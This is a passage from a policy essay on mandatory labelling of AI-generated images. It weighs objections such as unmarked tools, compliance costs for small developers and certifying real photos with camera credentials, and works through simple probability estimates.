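By late 2026 AI images were cheap and often very good, and the model predicts that platforms would stop requiring disclosure under those conditions. Meta instead tightened its disclosure rule that December. Its viewers may dislike AI content more than the model assumes, or Meta may have been concerned about regulators and its reputation, which the model omits.

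### Objections

Some critics reject mandatory labels altogether. Lisinska and Castro (2024) argue in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, a paper for the Center for Data Innovation, that these mandates are neither a reasonable nor an effective answer to misinformation, fraud and harmful deepfakes. One reason to agree is that people who intend to deceive can choose tools that add no mark.

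Some AI tools never mark their output, which limits what duties at the source can achieve but doesn't make them useless. Suppose 20 of every 100 misleading AI pictures come from such tools, and the other 80 go through the chain that delivers a label 34% of the time. Readers would then see labels on about 27 of the 100 instead of 34. Some deceptive pictures also come from tools that do mark, like the watermarked fake of Senator McConnell. The limit is more serious if the unmarked fakes do most of the harm, or if labels on other pictures make the unmarked ones more believable. Only measures that work without a mark can reach these fakes, such as platform detection or the removal of networks of fake accounts, which Knott and colleagues also recommend.

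A second complaint is that the duty burdens small developers. A detector and a watermark cost much the same to maintain regardless of how many customers a company has. At a hypothetical €50,000 a year, the cost is €10 per user for a tool with 5,000 users and a tenth of a cent for one with 50 million. EU law already takes such costs into account, but a full exemption for small firms would be risky, because small tools seldom marked their pictures in the 2025 audit and people who wanted unmarked pictures could switch to exempt tools. It would be better for model developers to build the watermark and detector into their models, so that the small firms using each model share one fixed cost. This is a good argument for binding model developers as well as providers, though it doesn't help a small firm that trains its own model.

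Others would rather certify real pictures than label AI ones. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects AI images to outnumber real ones and thinks it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake, according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. Photographers have a reason to cooperate because they want people to believe their pictures, and the approach doesn't require catching people who pass off AI images as real. It would also move much of the work from platforms such as Instagram to camera makers and photographers.

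Camera credentials help readers judge unlabelled pictures only when they are common. If half the pictures in a feed are AI-made and 10% of the genuine ones have a credential, a picture without one has a 53% chance of being AI-made, barely above the 50% chance for any picture in the feed. If 90% of the genuine pictures had credentials, the chance would be 91%. Credentials are currently far rarer than 10%, and if they became common, honest people without them would stand out. Gregory recommends that the law standardise disclosure for AI content but keep provenance for other media opt-in, with no personal data included by default.

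Certification can't replace disclosure for the town hall picture either. C's appeal is honest, and the picture is an AI illustration, so no camera could have signed it. A reader who knew that real photographs usually have credentials might work out that the picture was AI-made, but C could tell every reader with a two-word label.
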